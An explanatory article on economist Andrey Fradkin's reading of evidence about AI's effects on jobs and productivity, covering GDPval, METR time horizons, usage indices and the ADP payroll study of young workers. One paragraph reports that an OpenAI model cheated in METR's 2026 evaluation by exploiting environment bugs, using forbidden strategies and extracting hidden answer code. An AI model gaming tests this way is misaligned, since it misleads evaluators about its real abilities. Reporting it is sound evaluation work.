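# Andrey Fradkin on AI, jobs and productivity: how an empirical economist reads the evidence

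## Who is Andrey Fradkin, and how does Fradkin judge a study?

Andrey Fradkin is an economist who studies digital markets and artificial intelligence. He is a tenured associate professor of marketing at Boston University's Questrom School of Business, on leave and working on the economics of AI at Amazon, according to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Andrey Fradkin*. Amazon sells AI services, so it has a stake in many of the questions he discusses. He worked as a data scientist at Airbnb while completing a doctorate at Stanford, then became a postdoctoral fellow at the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, where he is still a Digital Fellow.

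Boston University's *Andrey Fradkin, PhD* lists his papers on the design of Airbnb's search and matching algorithm, reputation systems, online job search and workers' choices about retirement saving. Online platforms suit an economist who cares about cause and effect, because a company can change what some users see and compare them with users who saw no change. Boston University's *Andrey Fradkin* includes a talk on vertical integration and consumer choice that draws on a field experiment, which is run in a real market rather than a laboratory.

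Since late 2024 Fradkin has also co-hosted the podcast *Justified Posteriors* with Seth Benzell, an economist at Chapman University whose research, according to the podcast's newsletter, includes automation, networks and information systems. Krass recounts in *Economics and AI Meet on 'Justified Posteriors' Podcast* that the two met at MIT about a decade ago, when Fradkin was hosting an earlier podcast, *Economic Frontiers*. They release about two episodes a month to an audience of a few thousand. Most episodes discuss one paper or essay, and others feature a guest.

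### The procedure

Fradkin described the format in a note that appeared in Marginal Revolution's *New AI and economics podcast*. The hosts state their priors, read a paper, discuss it and then update. A prior is what someone believes before seeing a piece of evidence, often given as a probability, and the posterior is what they believe afterwards. Both terms come from Bayesian statistics. The odds on a claim after the evidence equal the odds before it, multiplied by how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

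According to the show notes for *Justified Posteriors*, the podcast Fradkin hosts with Benzell, a study of AI-run job interviews moved Fradkin from 20% to 75% on a claim about call centres and from 1% to 5% on interviews in general. In odds, a conversion the hosts don't make on air, the first change is from 4 to 1 against to 3 to 1 in favour, a factor of 12. The factor for interviews in general is only about 5. Fradkin's stated reason was that "we need to reorganize all of hiring first".

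That gap is typical of the podcast, *Justified Posteriors*. Its hosts, Fradkin and Benzell, often separate a narrow claim about what a study found from a broad claim about the world, and put a prior on each. In one episode they discussed an experiment in which Guess and colleagues worked with Meta to switch tens of thousands of Facebook and Instagram users from the usual algorithmic feed to a newest-first feed around the 2020 US election. Benzell gave a probability of about two-thirds that Facebook's algorithms had a real political influence. Fradkin expected tiny effects, and reminded Benzell that the experiment compared one feed with another, and that the effect of social media as a whole on politics was a much larger question. The experiment found almost no change in polarisation, political knowledge or reported turnout. This is strong evidence on the narrow claim but leaves the broad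 one fairly open, since, as the hosts note, small effects could build up over years or spill over to people outside the experiment.

Micro evidence consists of findings about particular tasks, workers, firms or platforms. An aggregate effect is an effect on a whole economy's output, employment or wages. Micro findings can't simply be added up to get the aggregate effect, because prices, wages and everyone's choices adjust to a change. Economists call the state after these adjustments general equilibrium. An example came up when Benzell and Fradkin interviewed the labour economist Ioana Marinescu on *Justified Posteriors* in June 2026. If a programme helps a few unemployed people apply for more jobs, they find work sooner. If it helps a large share of the people in the same labour market, the help stops working because they are all competing for the same vacancies, which even a good experiment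 on a few people would miss.

A study also has to get its narrow claim right. For that it needs identification, the reasoning that lets a researcher attribute a difference in the data to AI and not to something else. Fradkin has called the turn to causal identification more of a paradigm shift for economics than the Lucas critique, the famous argument that relationships found in past data can break down once policy changes and people respond.

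### What Fradkin looks for

Fradkin prefers experiments when he can run them. When Benzell asked how to study whether AI can persuade people, Fradkin called himself "a little old-school" and proposed running many experiments to find the messages that work best on a given type of person, then training a model on the results. He also steers conversations towards questions that data could settle. Bo Cowgill of Columbia Business School came on the show to discuss a paper on what happens to job applications when anyone can generate a polished one. Benzell suggested going through eight functions of language, from the informational to the magical. Fradkin asked to reframe the discussion around "what might be empirically falsifiable", such as how people will find jobs and how the market will adjust once language models write much of what applicants used to write. Cowgill could answer that from survey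 results, which pointed towards more costly and verifiable signals.

Experiments in this field test last year's models. Benzell says that Fradkin dislikes studies of what AI is like now and wants one that "gives you the arrow of where the AI is going". The remark introduced a study of political persuasion by Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues, who compared language models of many sizes. Fradkin expected diminishing returns to size, partly because a message that already persuades nearly everyone has little room to improve. The study did find that the gains levelled off, at around 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Readers can extrapolate from a curve like that, but it covers only model size, and Benzell pointed out that models also differ in how their makers tune them for a task.

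Fradkin ran into the same difficulty as a teacher. He wanted to devote one lecture of a doctoral course to artificial general intelligence but found no papers on it in business or economics journals, since it hasn't happened yet. He assigned *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay predicting very rapid progress, for a sense of how things look from inside an AI company. He paired it with a classic paper by Bresnahan and Trajtenberg on general purpose technologies and what determines how much firms invest in them.

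Fradkin also repeatedly asks for detail about specific industries, a habit that comes from his specialism. He works in industrial organisation, the study of how firms in a particular market compete, whose practitioners have spent years estimating the demand for things like cars and breakfast cereal. Fradkin says that they "constantly have this belief" that macroeconomists think so big-picture that they miss industry details that turn out to matter for the whole economy. He was partly joking, but the belief also explains why he measured who was buying which AI model when so many economists were estimating what AI would do to growth.

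### Fradkin's own study of the AI market

In *Demand for LLMs* (2025), Fradkin asked whether the companies that build large language models can expect lasting profits. Competition will push prices down to cost if the models are interchangeable, but if customers want different things from them, a company can charge more than cost even when a rival has a more capable model. Fradkin collected daily usage data from OpenRouter, a marketplace that lets developers reach hundreds of models through one interface. The data covered 249 models after cleaning and ran from 11 January to 11 April 2025. Fradkin used them to examine what happened around the releases of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

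Usage of each new model jumped and then settled within a few weeks, though some growth continued. Claude 3.7 Sonnet seemed to draw its users from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with no obvious effect on other companies' models. Gemini 2.0 Flash soon overtook all its comparison models without any visible drop in their usage, and Fradkin reads this as an expansion of the market. Apps also used more than one model. The coding tools Cline and Roo Code both used Claude 3.7 Sonnet most, with Gemini 2.5 Pro a strong second and several others behind.

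Fradkin concludes from this that models differ both vertically, in quality that everyone agrees on, and horizontally, in taste or fit, so that two buyers facing the same price choose differently. The best example is Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which developers used more than Gemini 2.5 Pro even though it cost $3 per million tokens (the word fragments by which providers measure use) against Gemini's $1.25, and scored 60.4% on a coding benchmark against Gemini's 72.9%. Fradkin leaves open whether the reason is brand, better integration with coding tools, or quality that benchmarks miss.

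The second finding comes from a before-and-after comparison, which depends on two assumptions that Fradkin states. The first is that nothing else of similar size, such as a large app joining OpenRouter, affected demand at the same time. The second is that the new model did not itself draw people to the platform or drive them away. The second assumption looks doubtful to me for early 2025, because daily usage on OpenRouter grew from around 50 billion tokens to over 250 billion in those three months.

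If a rival's usage stayed flat on a platform growing that quickly, the rival may have missed out on customers it would otherwise have gained. Some of the "new" demand may also have come from people who had been buying AI elsewhere.

Fradkin acknowledges in the paper that data from one platform are limited. OpenRouter's data exclude direct use of ChatGPT and similar products, as well as some popular coding apps such as Cursor, and its traffic leans heavily towards programming and role-playing characters. Fradkin could not estimate how demand responds to price because the data had no price changes for a given model. The app data are also limited because an app that uses five models may have users who each stick to one.

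Benzell judged the paper in the podcast's usual way, giving 99% to the claim that people try a hot new model when it comes out and 95% to the claim that releases differ in whether they take users from rivals. He then complained that Fradkin kept jumping from these findings to conclusions about the future of competition. The complaint was fair for a paper that Fradkin says he wrote in a week. By November 2025 Fradkin was presenting follow-up work that added usage data from Microsoft's Azure platform, according to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (2025). The added data partly addresses the worry about relying on a single source.

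### A worked example: scientists using GPT-5

In November 2025 OpenAI published a collection of cases in which scientists had used its model GPT-5, and the hosts recorded an episode on it that month. They began by asking how impressive the best case would be, and which way of using AI in science is the most promising, now and in five years: reproducing known results, searching the literature, working alongside a human, or working alone.

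On the first question, in the Justified Posteriors episode *Anecdotes from AI Supercharged Science*, Fradkin chose AI working alongside a human, both now and in five years. He considered AI doing research alone the "Holy Grail", but pointed out that much of physical science needs real experiments or very faithful simulations. Benzell chose literature search for now, and AI working alone within established theories for five years from now. On the second question, Fradkin expected to be "pretty impressed", or about 7 out of 10 according to the show notes. He reserved the top of the scale for results such as a solution to a long-standing open problem in mathematics, a widely useful new material or a cure for cancer.

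His prior came largely from using AI in his own work. In theory work, he found the models good at the fairly simple mathematics he needs, as long as he supervised them and went back and forth with them. They also checked his results, wrote them up and built simulations from his theoretical models. In empirical work, he could not give a model a natural experiment and ask for the causal effect, but once he had sketched the identification strategy, it could repeat an analysis of one country for another. He saw no reason to give such work to an undergraduate assistant unless the student was truly excellent, because explaining the task took longer than doing it with AI. He did not get from AI the new ideas that a capable graduate student comes back with. This account is now dated, since by October 2026 Irwin was describing AI tools in *AI economic research is getting really good* as "shockingly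 good" at much of what economists produce.

Benzell warned before they started that the cases were a "highly selected sample" from a company with a product to sell. OpenAI's *Early experiments in accelerating science with GPT-5* (2025) also describes them as curated illustrations, not a systematic sample. Even so, some results were mixed. In one case, GPT-5 improved a published mathematical bound from 1/L to 1.5/L, short of the 1.75/L that researchers already knew. In another, it repeatedly gave wrong answers, then gave a right one that had already been published, without crediting the source. It also found published solutions to ten of the mathematician Paul Erdős's problems that the researchers had believed were open, and gave a key hint towards solving another.

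Fradkin's co-host, Benzell, thought the literature search was the clearest win. Fradkin doubted it would carry over to empirical fields, which he called "littered with terrible research". He was more impressed by the mathematics. He argued that very few people can work at that level, so saving them time is worth a lot, and that most scientists need much easier mathematics than those few people do.

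By the end, Fradkin had not changed his view of the best way to use AI, and nothing had astonished him. Benzell came away thinking that AI would be able to work alone on frontier mathematics sooner than he had supposed. Fradkin was right not to change his view much on this evidence, because a company looking for a dozen successes could probably find them even if its model helped scientists only occasionally. His confidence that AI makes researchers more productive is harder to reconcile with his preference for experiments. He knew that sceptics distrust people's impressions of their own productivity, and said simply that he disagreed. When Benzell reminded him that OpenAI was promoting a $200-a-month subscription, Fradkin pointed to the credibility of mathematicians such as Timothy Gowers, a co-author of the report, and Terence Tao.

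Fradkin also mentioned forecasts that AI would solve the Millennium Problems, a set of open questions in mathematics, by 2030. Benzell sounded doubtful about one of them, the Riemann hypothesis. In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to another, the Navier–Stokes problem, found by its AI agents (Live Science, *Why would you ruin your career?*, September 2026). A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, made with AI, followed in November. Fradkin's prediction that scientists will still mostly be working alongside AI runs until late 2030.

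## What can exposure scores, usage data and benchmarks say about jobs?

Economists and AI companies have tried to measure AI's potential and current use at work before any effect shows up in employment statistics. Some estimate which tasks AI could speed up, some track what people already ask it to do, and others give it professional work and grade the results. Fradkin and Benzell have discussed all three approaches on the podcast.

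### Exposure scores

*GPTs are GPTs* (2023), by Tyna Eloundou, Daniel Rock and colleagues, estimated how exposed US jobs are to large language models. It used O*NET, a US government database that lists the tasks in each occupation. Human annotators and GPT-4 both rated whether a model could cut the time needed for each task by at least half without lowering quality. A task was directly exposed if a chat interface was enough, and indirectly exposed if someone would first have to build software around the model. All other tasks were unexposed. A job's exposure score is the share of its tasks that are exposed, with indirectly exposed tasks counted at half weight in the main version. The paper estimated that about 80% of US workers were in jobs with at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and about 19% were in jobs with at least half exposed.

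These numbers are not forecasts of job losses. If a paralegal can summarise a contract in one hour instead of two, the law firm might employ fewer paralegals, take on more contracts, or give its paralegals other work. The exposure score is the same in each case. Rock made this point on the podcast, where he distinguished exposure from automation.

His reply is right, but it means a high score only marks a job as likely to change, without indicating the direction of the change. The scores are still useful to researchers because they existed before most of the outcomes did, so nobody could choose the "exposed" jobs to fit a result. A study of payroll records uses them this way. The scores' main weakness is that the raters judged work they mostly didn't do themselves, with the models of 2023 in mind.

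### Counting what people use AI for

The Anthropic Economic Index uses records of what people ask AI to do instead of guesses about what it could do. Its first paper, published in early 2025, used an automated system to sort about four million conversations with Anthropic's model Claude into O*NET tasks. Computer and mathematical work, mostly programming, made up 37% of the conversations. About 36% of occupations showed some AI use in at least a quarter of their tasks. The paper classed 57% of the conversations as augmentation, in which the person and the model work together, and 43% as automation, in which the person hands over the task.

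Fradkin gave the index as one of two example topics when he introduced the podcast to readers of Marginal Revolution. The hosts objected that the sorting can count personal use as economic activity, since a question about dinner can end up under a cook's tasks. They also objected that people checked only a small number of the automated classifications, and that the users of one company's product are not a sample of workers, which matters a lot for Claude because it is so popular with programmers.

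Fradkin defended the paper because its authors claim to track use, not to forecast AI's impact. That seems fair, and his own study of OpenRouter needs the same defence. But it means the index can show little about jobs. A task can fill many conversations because AI does it well, or because AI does it badly and people have to keep asking. The notes to the Justified Posteriors episode *Evaluating GDPVal, OpenAI's Eval for Economic Value* describe both the index and *GPTs are GPTs* as less directly tied to economic value than GDPVal.

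### GDPval: grading the work itself

Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) built that benchmark, *GDPval*, at OpenAI. They picked the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP, and within them 44 well-paid occupations whose work is mostly digital. People in these occupations together earn about $3 trillion a year. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. Fradkin read one out on the podcast, in which a manufacturing engineer has to redesign the final test of a cable-spooling truck for underground mines so that the test no longer needs two people, and present the design in a PDF.

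For 220 of the tasks, other professionals compared the AI's work with a human expert's without being told which was which. Each comparison took over an hour on average. The blinding was imperfect, because AI work has recognisable patterns and Grok's sometimes included its name.

Fradkin and Benzell both expected the AI to win about 10% of the time. Fradkin based his estimate on trying to make documents and presentations with AI, which rarely worked on the first attempt even when he wrote careful instructions. The best model, Claude Opus 4.1, scored 47.6%, and GPT-5 High scored 38.8%. Their estimate was about right for GPT-4o, an older model that scored 12.5%. Fradkin pointed out that GPT-4o was close to what many people had been using until that summer.

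The 47.6% includes ties, although the show notes call it a win rate. The hosts had asked how often the AI would win, so their error was somewhat smaller than it appears. Epoch AI, a research group that republishes the scores, says the public leaderboard reports both wins alone and wins plus ties.

Fradkin moved only to 30% and Benzell to 25%. Fradkin's reason was that OpenAI had graded 220 of the 1,320 tasks, and he assumed there was "some selection in there". But in the paper, reviewers rated the 220 tasks slightly harder than the full set (3.32 out of 5, against 3.20), so OpenAI does not seem to have picked the easy ones.

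A better reason for caution is OpenAI's earlier choice of what could count as a task. GDPval leaves out work that depends on unwritten knowledge, proprietary software or communication between people, and it gives the model all the context at once. GPT-5 did worse when Patwardhan and colleagues cut the prompts to 42% of their original length, so that it had to work out for itself where to find things and how to approach the problem. Fradkin's 30% is a defensible guess for knowledge work in general, but too low for the tasks OpenAI tested.

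### How much do the graders agree?

Two human graders agreed only 71% of the time. One host of Justified Posteriors said that if he had to criticize any part of the paper, it would be this. The host was probably Fradkin. The transcript seems to swap the speakers' names for part of the episode, but the same speaker later addresses his co-host as "Seth". The speaker suggested that the graders may not have had strong enough incentives to work out which document was better, or that experts may have different tastes. He left open whether those tastes are only aesthetic or reflect something that matters for the job.

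In a further check in the paper, OpenAI asked other experts how bad GPT-5's work was in the comparisons it had lost. In 23% of the ratings, these experts thought GPT-5's version was better than the human's. They rated it "bad" or "catastrophic" in about 29%, and acceptable but weaker than the human's in the remaining ratings, roughly half.

Only about 3% of GPT-5's losses were catastrophic, such as insulting a customer or recommending fraud, which comes to under 2% of everything it produced. Whether this is tolerable depends on who checks the work. One of the hosts, again probably Fradkin, pointed out that organisations already have many checks on what their employees produce.

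Fradkin was also wary of the results for single occupations. Claude appeared to beat human private detectives, and he wondered whether detectives are good at investigating but not so good at presentations. Each occupation had five graded tasks, so the data can't support much more than speculation like this.

### The 39% and 63% savings

According to the show notes, GPT-5 gives "a 39% speed improvement and a 63% cost improvement" over a person working alone. These figures are ratios of 1.39 and 1.63 that come from a formula, not from timing people as they worked with AI.

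The formula assumes that an expert asks the model for a piece of work, reviews it, and asks again if it isn't good enough. Doing a task by hand takes 404 minutes on average. The model needs about 4.5 minutes and the review 109. GPT-5's success rate is 39%, so the expert needs 1/0.39, or about 2.6, attempts on average. The expected time is therefore

(4.5 + 109) / 0.39 ≈ 291 minutes,

and 404/291 is about 1.39. The expert spends 28% less time, not 39% less. The same calculation for cost gives about 39% less, not 63% less. If the expert tries the model only once and then does the work by hand when it fails, the ratios fall to 1.12 for time and 1.18 for cost. With GPT-4o, endless retrying would more than double the time.

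The 1.39 also depends on GPT-5 having the same chance of success on every task. If it succeeded 68% of the time on half the tasks and 10% of the time on the other half, the average would still be 39%, but the expert would need nearly six attempts per task on average instead of 2.6. A sensible person would give up on using the model for the hard tasks well before that, so the true saving is probably closer to the try-once figures. Patwardhan and colleagues argue that the formula understates the saving, because experts improve their prompts after a failure and get faster at reviewing. Both points are reasonable, and only an experiment with real workers could show which effect is larger.

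### The meetings argument

Fradkin doubts that professionals would lose their jobs even if AI produced every document as well as they do. He bases this on his own work at a company, where he spends much of his time in meetings. As far as he can tell, AI cannot automate his part in them.

He sees an organisation as something that decides where to put resources. Presentations and reports feed into those decisions, but they aren't the final output. Meetings also build agreement and make sure everyone knows why a decision was made, so they have to happen even if the chief executive has already decided.

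Benzell agreed that jobs don't match the tasks in GDPval, and asked whether a firm could separate the parts that AI does well from the rest. He gave the example of a bus company deciding when to replace an engine. AI could do the research, but the firm might still want a person it can hold responsible, or someone who would hear in a meeting about the one odd circumstance in a hundred that changes the answer. But he also objected to Fradkin's argument on the grounds that a company doesn't need to coordinate people whose work it doesn't need. Fradkin accepted this, and conceded that organisations made up of AIs might not need such meetings.

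The argument gives a good upper limit on the time AI can save in a firm organised as firms are now. If someone spends half of a 40-hour week producing documents, a 28% saving on those 20 hours is 5.6 hours, or 14% of the week. The meetings are a bottleneck, a step that AI does not speed up and that limits the gain from speeding up the rest.

The claim is weaker when applied to jobs. Many people attend meetings because they wrote the report under discussion, so a firm that needs fewer people to write reports may also need fewer people in meetings. GDPval can't be used to test this because it excludes communication between people by design.

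Benzell still tried to put a dollar value on the results. If AI could automate a third of the $3 trillion that workers in these occupations earn, that would be $1 trillion a year. He called this about a twelfth of the economy and compared it with Daron Acemoglu's estimate of about 1%. But a twelfth is its share of labour income. As a share of US GDP, $1 trillion is a little over 3%, so the two estimates are closer than he suggested.

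### METR's measure of task length

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures them by the length of the tasks they can complete. Its paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) estimates how long skilled people need for each of a set of mostly software tasks and tests AI models on the same tasks. For each model, it fits a curve relating the chance of success to the task's length. The model's time horizon is the length at which this curve crosses 50%, measured by how long a person would need, not how long the model runs. The paper found that the horizon had been doubling about every seven months.

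Fradkin called this the most influential evaluation of AI progress in the world. In their episode about it, he and Benzell first discussed whether time or money is the better measure. Fradkin said both reduce complicated bundles of tasks to a single scale. It's often unclear what an employer is paying for, which may be a document, having someone on call, or having someone be responsible. Measuring by time is also difficult, because people work at very different speeds and it's unclear how to add up a chain of tasks. Fradkin thought time was more useful for now, mostly because it is easier to estimate. Benzell started out undecided, but noted that the economic value of a task can change even when the AI hasn't.

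GDPval's measure is closer to METR's than the difference in units suggests, because GDPval calculates a task's dollar value by multiplying the self-reported hours it takes by the occupation's median wage. GDPval also found that models did best on tasks of under two hours and steadily worse on longer ones, which is consistent with METR's findings and covers a much wider range of occupations.

The hosts then asked when AI would be able to do a month of human work by itself. Their example was writing a solid second draft of an economics paper, given the data and the research question. Fradkin gave even odds that this would happen within five years and was nearly certain it would within ten, and Benzell said almost the same. Their forecasts roughly match the trend. The best model in the original study had a horizon of about an hour, and a month of work is about 167 hours, or between seven and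 eight doublings. At seven months per doubling, that would take a little over four years.

The 50% threshold is lenient for questions about jobs, because few employers would keep someone who failed half their assignments. The hosts also questioned whether finishing one ten-hour task is the same as reliably finishing ten one-hour tasks. A model that succeeds at each one-hour step 90% of the time completes ten in a row only 35% of the time, unless it corrects its mistakes. Long tasks in real workplaces also tend to be messier than test tasks, because goals change and workers need to consult colleagues.

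By 2026 the time horizon had a more basic problem: it could depend heavily on how evaluators treated cheating, as it did when METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. The model exploited bugs in the test environment and used forbidden strategies, and in one task it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic setup. Counting these runs as successes makes the horizon partly a measure of skill at cheating, while counting them as failures may understate what the model could have done honestly. METR also needed OpenAI's approval to publish the post.

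### Is extra intelligence worth less and less?

A longer horizon or a higher score matters for work only if users benefit from it. Fradkin examined this in *Measuring Diminishing Returns to LLM Intelligence*, a July 2026 post in the Justified Posteriors newsletter that uses preference data from Arena. On Arena's site, a user types a request, sees answers from two anonymous models, and votes for one before learning which models they were. According to a talk published by AI Engineer (2026), users have cast more than 5.5 million votes on text answers since 2023.

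A formula converts votes like these into ratings, so that the gap between two models' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other. With a gap of 100 points, the higher-rated model wins about 64% of the time. Returns diminish if equal gains in capability, measured in some other way, bring smaller and smaller increases in how often users prefer the model's answers. Fradkin had expected the same pattern for political persuasion.

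Arena's data are useful to an economist because they record users' choices and cover several years of models. But users also pick the questions, and if most of them ask for things that last year's model already did well, a much better model will win only slightly more often, even if it can do a week of engineering that the old one couldn't. The votes can therefore show diminishing returns in ordinary chat even when the returns in specialised work are large.

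In *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) expect the first trillion dollars of AI revenue to come from a few fields such as chip design, finance and cybersecurity. They think it is a mistake to build a benchmark from shares of GDP or the O*NET job list. The best model scores 12% on their test. Their approach may be right for tracking the frontier, but it leaves out government, real estate and insurance, which is a drawback for studying jobs because many people work in those sectors.

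### Will people still work "by hand"?

In the GDPval episode, the hosts also forecast what share of workers who now produce digital documents would still do so "by hand" in two years, instead of mainly managing AI agents. Fradkin began at 90% and ended at 85%, excluding programmers, while Benzell stayed at 95%. Both counted constant back-and-forth with an AI as working by hand, so their forecasts would be too high only if many people delegated whole pieces of work and did little more than touch up the result.

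GDPval scores have risen quickly since then, with several models above 50% and the best at roughly 74% when ties count. OpenAI reported no GDPval result for GPT-6 Astra, according to an October 2026 article in EconoTimes, so there is no newer figure for its strongest models. The company did publish results on other tests of office work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests how well a model operates a computer, at about 40 minutes per task. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% at about 75 minutes.

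Fradkin's forecast can still be right despite this evidence, because he based it on people's habits. He called it "almost orthogonal" to how capable the models are. He saw many people around him ignoring useful tools, and thought that people may conclude too much from one bad experience with a prompt. He expected adoption to grow through finished applications that hide the prompting from the user.

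Usage data are therefore the better test. OpenAI's economists found that weekly requests to its frontier models per active business user rose 3.5-fold between April and November 2026, according to a summary by Newsroom America. They also linked gains on benchmarks to faster growth in use, which is evidence that capability and adoption are related. But the figure covers only people who already use the models. Technical departments also led the growth, whereas Fradkin had set programmers aside. And a count of requests doesn't distinguish an employee who delegates a report from one who goes back and forth over it forty times.

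The two years end in November 2027. Fradkin's 85% still looks reasonable for workers outside software. Benzell's 95% looks more likely to be wrong, because it included programmers and allows for only one worker in twenty to become a manager of agents.

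## Is AI already changing who is hired and what they earn?

In September 2025 Fradkin called his co-host, Benzell, back from paternity leave to record what they billed as their first "emergency" episode. It was about a new paper that many people took as the first evidence that AI was reducing jobs for young workers. The latest version, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), covers US employment up to June 2026.

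### The payroll records

The data come from ADP, which runs payroll for firms with over 26 million US workers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues use data on 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month, all at firms that stay in the records from January 2021 onwards. They sort occupations into five groups by exposure to AI, mostly using the scores from *GPTs are GPTs*, and compare employment in each group by age.

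The first version reported a 13% relative fall in employment among 22–25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations by July 2025. The regression behind that figure adjusts for shocks to whole firms, so cuts that a firm made across its whole staff in a bad year would not count as evidence about AI.

The 2026 version leads with a simpler number. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of 22–25-year-olds fell about 11% in the two most exposed groups of jobs and grew about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed jobs is therefore about 81% (0.89/1.10) of what it would have been had it kept pace with the rest, a shortfall of 19%. The same calculation gave 15% in July 2025. The earlier figure of 13% was calculated differently, so it isn't directly comparable. The simpler calculation also controls for fewer of the other possible causes of the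 fall.

Older workers in the same occupations show no comparable gap. This is the paper's best evidence that something unusual is happening, because a slump in demand for software, for example, should hurt programmers of 40 as well as those of 23. The fall is also concentrated in occupations where people mostly use Claude to hand over whole tasks. Young workers' employment grew about 10 percentage points less in occupations one standard deviation higher on that measure. Where people mostly work alongside the model, employment was flat or rising. These categories come from the Anthropic Economic Index, so they depend on the automated sorting of conversations, which the hosts had criticised.

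The notes to the emergency episode don't include a prior or posterior for either host. But in *Can an AI Interview You Better Than a Human?*, while discussing a hiring experiment with Benzell, Fradkin said he always teaches students to worry if several things change at the same time as the treatment. That concern applies here because a lot changed in the American economy around November 2022.

### What else could explain the fall?

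Interest rates are the most obvious alternative explanation. The Federal Reserve raised them by more than five percentage points between March 2022 and the summer of 2023. Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026), two economists at Google, argue that the increases explain the pattern better than AI does. According to Axios' *The Fed may have crushed entry-level jobs more than AI* (2026), they place the turning point for exposed workers months before ChatGPT's release. Google sells AI and presumably has an interest in this conclusion, but the timing is still a fair objection.

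Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) replied in February with *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, which found that the jobs most exposed to AI tend to be less sensitive to interest rates. Construction, for example, is very sensitive to rates and barely exposed to AI. Young workers in AI-exposed jobs did worse both in occupations that are more sensitive to rates and in those that are less sensitive. In the August revision, controlling for interest rates changes the estimated gap between the most and least exposed groups only from 17.9 to 17.8 percentage points.

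This answers the simple version of the objection. It is less convincing for office jobs, because the measure of rate sensitivity uses data from before 2020, mostly reflects industries that produce goods, and doesn't separate young workers from old ones. The authors mention these limits. They also concede that, with their strictest controls, the fall becomes significant only in 2024, and they attribute the earlier falls at least partly to other causes.

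A second possibility is that firms hired too many people during the pandemic and then corrected. The records partly support this. Young workers' employment in the most exposed occupations rose about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed by mid-2020, and has since fallen about 30 points. The first 13 points of that fall only reversed the earlier rise. But the gap was back at its 2018–2019 level by November 2022, when a correction should have stopped, and the fall continued for more than three years after that. The fall is also not confined to technology companies, since the results change little when Brynjolfsson and colleagues leave out computer occupations or technology firms.

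A general hiring freeze is harder to rule out. The gap opened because firms hired fewer young people, not because they dismissed more. That could be because AI now does the work of new recruits, but any other reason for not recruiting would have the same effect, since workers leave the age group when they turn 26 and nobody replaces them. Jobs that need a degree are especially exposed to this problem because they depend more on hiring people aged 22 and over. The authors reply that a similar gap appears in jobs that don't need a degree and among 18–21-year-olds, where the problem should be smaller.

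Controlling for education changes the results most. With the share of graduates in each occupation held constant, the gap halves, from 18 percentage points to 9, and is only weakly significant. In the larger sample of firms, which starts in 2021, the gap drops from 19 points to 6 and is no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. Students who missed a lot of teaching during the pandemic may be less attractive to employers, in which case the smaller figure is closer to AI's effect. Or AI may be good at the kind of knowledge that universities teach, in which case controlling for education removes part of AI's effect. The data can't distinguish between these explanations, because none of the least exposed occupations has a graduate share above 35%.

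The other serious problem is that the gap looks much smaller in national data. In the American Community Survey, the most exposed young workers fell behind the least exposed by 2.2 percentage points between 2022 and 2024, a difference within the margin of error. The corresponding figure in the ADP records is 13.2. ADP's clients in the sample are larger than average and have more staff in exposed occupations. The national comparison also ends in 2024, about when the paper's strictest estimates begin to show an effect, so it reveals little about the period since. But it suggests that much of the early gap was specific to these firms or had little to do with AI.

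Economic Innovation Group's *Smells Like Teen Unemployment* reports that unemployment among 15–18-year-olds has risen 4 percentage points from its post-pandemic low, compared with 1.5 points for recent graduates. Few teenagers do work that a language model could take over, so something other than AI is clearly hurting young workers. The ADP sample would largely miss this because it covers full-time employees and includes too few workers from shops, hotels and restaurants.

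The evidence supports a real and growing gap among ADP's clients, and AI is a plausible cause of some of it after 2024. But the evidence does not support 19% as an estimate of AI's effect, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues, who call their results descriptive, don't offer it as one.

### Why the labour market as a whole looks calm

In July 2026 the hosts of Justified Posteriors interviewed Martha Gimbel, who runs the Budget Lab at Yale, in an episode titled "No AI Jobs Apocalypse (Yet)". Gimbel's group looks at the mix of occupations across the whole economy. If AI were automating jobs on a large scale, the share of workers in the most vulnerable occupations should shrink. Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now* reports that the group found the mix broadly stable over the 33 months after ChatGPT's release. According to Charter, Gimbel and her co-authors called fears about AI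 and jobs "largely speculative" but cautioned that their data can't predict what comes next. The economist Jed Kolko came to much the same view in July 2026 in EconoFact's *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs* (2026), which describes effects on share prices, investment and electricity demand, but very little effect so far on jobs.

This is compatible with the payroll study, which also finds no widespread displacement. Employment in its sample rose about 6% between November 2022 and June 2026, and about 4% even in the most exposed fifth of occupations. Workers aged 22–25 made up less than a tenth of the sample, and about 57% of them were in the two most exposed groups. An 11% fall in employment among these exposed young workers equals roughly 0.6% of the whole sample. A change of that size could barely show in the national mix of occupations and still matter a great deal to people leaving university.

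Pay has also changed little. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found little difference in base pay by age or exposure. Starting pay for young recruits has no obvious relationship with exposure either. Firms that want fewer young people for exposed jobs would be expected to offer them less, so this is some evidence against a large fall in demand, though not decisive. Firms are often slow to cut pay, and the records leave out bonuses, commissions and shares, which are largest in some of the most exposed jobs. AI may also remove the easy parts of a job, so that the firm needs fewer people but the ones who remain are more expert and earn more.

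### Will AI widen wage gaps?

Before reading a model of AI in organisations, Fradkin gave a 55% chance that AI agents would widen wage gaps, while Benzell gave 25%. Benzell based his estimate partly on *Generative AI at Work*, by Erik Brynjolfsson and two co-authors, which studied customer-support staff who used an AI assistant and found that novices gained the most. If that held everywhere, AI would bring less skilled workers closer to the best, and the wage gap between them might shrink.

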